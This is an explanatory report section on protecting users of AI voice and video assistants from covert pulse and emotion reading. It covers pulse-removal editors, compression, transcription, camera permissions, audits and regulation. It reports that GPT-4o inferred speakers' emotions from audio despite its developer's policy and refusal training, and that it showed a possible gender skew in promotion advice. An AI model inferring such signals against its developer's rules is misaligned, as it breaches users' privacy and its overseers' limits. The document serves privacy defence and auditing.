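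In *Intervention-Based Self-Supervised Learning*, Niu, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe a newer editor that separates a video into layers and changes only the blurred colour layer, leaving brightness and fine detail untouched. After it removed the pulse, four pulse-reading programs gave average rates of 2 to 6 beats per minute, where the target was 0. These averages are too low to be real pulses, so the programs probably found nothing in most clips and an ordinary pulse in a few. In *Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations*, Zhou, Paruchuri and colleagues (2025) describe a system that sets the pulse to a requested rate. It can also remove the pulse, but traces of the original rhythm sometimes remain. It also shrinks the face to 72 by 72 pixels, which is too coarse for a video call.

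Researchers usually measure damage to the picture with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where higher values mean less damage. At 40 decibels, a typical pixel is off by about 2.5 steps out of 255, and at 70 by less than 0.1.

| Method | Heart rate reading afterwards | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging 20 frames | Wrong by about 22 beats per minute | About 27 (calculated from the squared error) |
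| Adding a false pulse | Wrong by about 49 at rest | About 68 |
| Stand-in for Privacy-Phys | Wrong by about 20 to 36 at rest | About 33 |
| PulseEdit, rebuilt from its description | 15 to 20 away from the chosen rate | 42 to 43 |
| System that sets a requested rate | 10 to 11 away from the chosen rate | 38 to 40 |
| Editing the colour layer | 2 to 6, where 0 means no pulse | 71 to 73 |

These figures come from different videos and different pulse readers, so small differences mean little. Even the same method can score very differently. On one dataset, Niu and colleagues list PulseEdit at 57.8 decibels, while the version Zhou and colleagues rebuilt reached 42.7. Elgendi and colleagues' version of Privacy-Phys may also perform worse than the original, because the original network was not public and they had to substitute another.

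The more serious weakness is that the tests used pulse readers designed for unedited video. A company could train a reader on filtered video, and nobody knows how well these methods would work against it. Removing the pulse also doesn't stop software from reporting a false one, like those Speth and colleagues found.

Disguising a person's face in video does not reliably remove the pulse signal. *How Private is Private?* (2026) compared methods of hiding identity in video and found that some destroy the signal while others leave it almost intact.

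### Whether compression already does the job

Video compression weakens the pulse signal, so an ordinary call may already hide much of it. *Spatial Artifact Coherence Determines Codec Robustness in Patch-Based rPPG* (Ben Ahmed, 2026) compared pulse waves recovered from videos of 40 people with those from a contact sensor. With the study's best method, the average correlation was 0.30 for uncompressed video. It was 0.10 with H.264, a common streaming format, and about 0.01 with the newer H.265, when both formats stored mostly the changes between frames. With the older MPEG-4, it was 0.02 or less.

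Other studies disagree about how much of the pulse signal survives video compression. *Deep Pulse-Signal Magnification for remote Heart Rate Estimation in Compressed Videos* (2024) cites one that found a usable signal only above 10 megabits per second, far more than most calls use. But in *Real-time Webcam Heart-Rate and Variability Estimation with Clean Ground Truth for Evaluation* (2020), H.265 compression cut the data rate from 26 to 0.26 megabits per second and raised the heart rate error by only about 0.3 beats per minute. The results may differ partly because a program can find a pulse's rate after its exact shape is lost, and because the 2020 test used an easy dataset.

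Compression is therefore a poor safeguard, even if it often works. The company chooses the format, and a better connection can make the pulse detectable again. Ben Ahmed tested only hand-designed methods, but *Deep Pulse-Signal Magnification for remote Heart Rate Estimation in Compressed Videos* presents a neural network built to recover heart rate from compressed video. Researchers have also designed compression that preserves the pulse.

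Sending fewer frames per second is more dependable. *Capturing the pulse*, a review of camera methods, reports that reconstructing any human pulse requires more than 8 frames per second. Google's Live API takes one frame per second, which is enough for tasks such as looking at a broken tap.

### Transcribing speech on the device

Google Cloud's *Send audio and video streams* specifies raw audio at 16,000 samples per second, which preserves the pitch, pauses and trembling in the user's voice. Developers could instead convert speech to text on the phone and send only the text.

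He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, argue for removing these signals before the assistant receives them whenever a task does not need the sound. They apply the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule from the 1970s that gives each part of a system only the access it needs. A program for reading documents, for example, should not have access to the microphone. By the same rule, an assistant that sets timers and answers questions needs only the user's words.

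Their main evidence is that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a deployed model, could infer speakers' emotions in a simulated workplace, although OpenAI's policy forbade this and the company had trained the model to refuse. When the researchers supplied only a transcript, the model always refused. Critics reply that better training is simpler than rebuilding the system, and newer models may well refuse more reliably. But a model that receives only text cannot analyse tone, even if its training to refuse fails.

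Transcription has drawbacks. "There's someone at the door" means one thing in a cheerful voice and another in a whisper at three in the morning. A language tutor cannot correct pronunciation from text, and the hesitant traveller in the study by Liu and colleagues would get the worse flight. Speech recognisers also make more mistakes with accents that are rare in their training data, and the assistant could not check the transcript against the sound.

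It also protects less than one might expect, because most of the information about mood in Koch and colleagues' recordings was in the words.

A compromise is to alter the sound instead of discarding it. He et al. suggest changing pitch and other features that identify the speaker, but say the effect on language models is an open question. Disguising identity would not necessarily hide stress, and it even improved the stress detector built by Viswanathan et al. The phone could also send the transcript with a short label, such as "whispering" or "hesitant", which the user could see and switch off. In the EU, though, software that labels speech "hesitant" might count as emotion recognition.

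For most users the sensible default is probably text, with raw sound for a task that needs it, such as a language lesson.

### Permissions and app store rules

Processing on the device helps only if the phone discards the signal. If an app measures stress on the phone and sends the company only the word "stressed", the company can still time an offer to the user's stress. The operating system therefore has to filter out the signal before the camera feed reaches the app.

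Apple and Google already make apps ask for separate permission to read heart rate from a watch. An app that calculates heart rate from the camera needs only permission to use the camera. Operating systems could close this gap by splitting the camera permission into three:

- "See my surroundings" would give the app one picture per second from the rear camera.
- "See my face" would give it normal video with the pulse removed.
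- "Measure my body" would give it unfiltered video for, say, 30 seconds, with a sign on the screen throughout.

A user who asked for her pulse would grant the last permission for a single reading, and a patient could do the same on a call with a doctor. Elgendi and colleagues propose instead giving the doctor a key that reverses the filter, but the reversal is exact only with lossless video, which ordinary calls do not use.

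The main technical obstacle is speed. A phone would have to filter about 30 frames per second throughout a call without draining the battery. Elgendi and colleagues expect their filter to be fast enough, since it handles each frame separately, but they did not time it. The permission would also not protect someone who uses an assistant in a computer's browser, unless browser makers adopted it too.

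App stores can also restrict how apps use these signals. Apple's developer guidelines already bar apps from using data from facial mapping tools, including those that work through the camera, for marketing or advertising. Timing an offer by a pulse read from the user's face arguably breaks that rule, though a developer could reply that averaging the colour of a cheek is not facial mapping. A clearer rule would name bodily measurements taken by camera or microphone. Apple's reviewers can inspect the app but not the developer's servers, so such a rule works best together with a filter that removes the signals.

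### An audit that changes only the pulse or the tone

If a company does receive the signals, outsiders can test whether it uses them. A simple test by He and colleagues used 43 synthetic voices that all said "I consider myself a great construction worker". The researchers asked GPT-4o whether to promote each speaker. It favoured 13 of the 20 male voices (65%) and 8 of the 23 female ones (35%). Chance could plausibly produce this gap, and other versions of the test showed less bias or none. The method is still sound, because only the voice differed.

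Pulse editors make the same test possible for video. When Niu and colleagues changed the rate of the pulse, the result was within 3 beats per minute of the target on average, and the picture looked the same. Suppose a regulator suspects that an assistant offers paid upgrades to stressed users. An actor records the user's side of a call from a fixed script, and the auditor plays different versions to the assistant:

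| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Pulse edited from 65 to 100 beats per minute | Whether the pulse changes the replies |
| Pulse removed and put back at 65 (control) | Whether the editing itself changes them |
| Same words in a stressed voice | Whether tone changes the replies |
| Same words in a second calm recording (control) | Whether any new recording changes them |
| Script with "I'm really stressed" added | Whether the audit can detect a reaction at all |

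The auditor compares each edited version with its own control and decides beforehand what to measure, such as offers, prices, the length of replies, and attempts to prolong the call. Each call should use a new account, so that the assistant's memory of one call cannot affect the next, and each account should be assigned to a version at random.

A language model's answers vary, so the audit needs many calls. If 5% of calm calls and 20% of stressed ones led to an offer, about 75 calls per version would probably reveal the difference. If the rates were 5% and 8%, the auditor would need over 1,000 per version.

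A negative result may also mean that compression removed the edited pulse on the way, so the auditor should send the video through similar compression and check that a pulse reader can still find it. An assistant that compares users with their own past calls would also pass a test on new accounts, so the auditor would have to build up several weeks of calls first. A positive result shows only that the signal changes the replies, and someone has to judge whether the change serves the user. For example, the audit will also flag an assistant that asks a crying user whether she is all right.

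### Who would have to act

Phone makers would have to build the filters and permissions, and they have mixed motives. Apple and Google can sell privacy as a feature, but both also make assistants that could benefit from the signals. If they limited other companies' assistants but exempted their own, they would invite complaints from competition authorities.

Assistant companies would have to choose to receive text instead of sound. Fear of lawsuits in Illinois gives them one reason to do so, since a company that never receives a voice can hardly make a voiceprint from it. But a model that responds directly to sound can answer faster, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* advertises adapting to the user's expression as a feature. Companies are unlikely to give up these advantages for every user unless they are required to.

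European data protection authorities may already have the power to require companies to remove these signals before the assistant receives them. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs, and to build that limit into their products by default. An authority could ask a company why a timer needs the user's tone of voice, and order it to stop collecting it if it has no good answer. In the United States, a settlement with a state attorney general or the FTC could impose a similar limit, but only on the company that settles.

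Independent researchers could run audits now if companies let them. He and colleagues relied on OpenAI's exemption for good-faith safety testing, and other companies could offer the same. Regulators could go further and require an audit before a company launches a feature that reads emotions. The most natural time to start under the EU AI Act would be December 2027, when the duties for high-risk emotion recognition begin.
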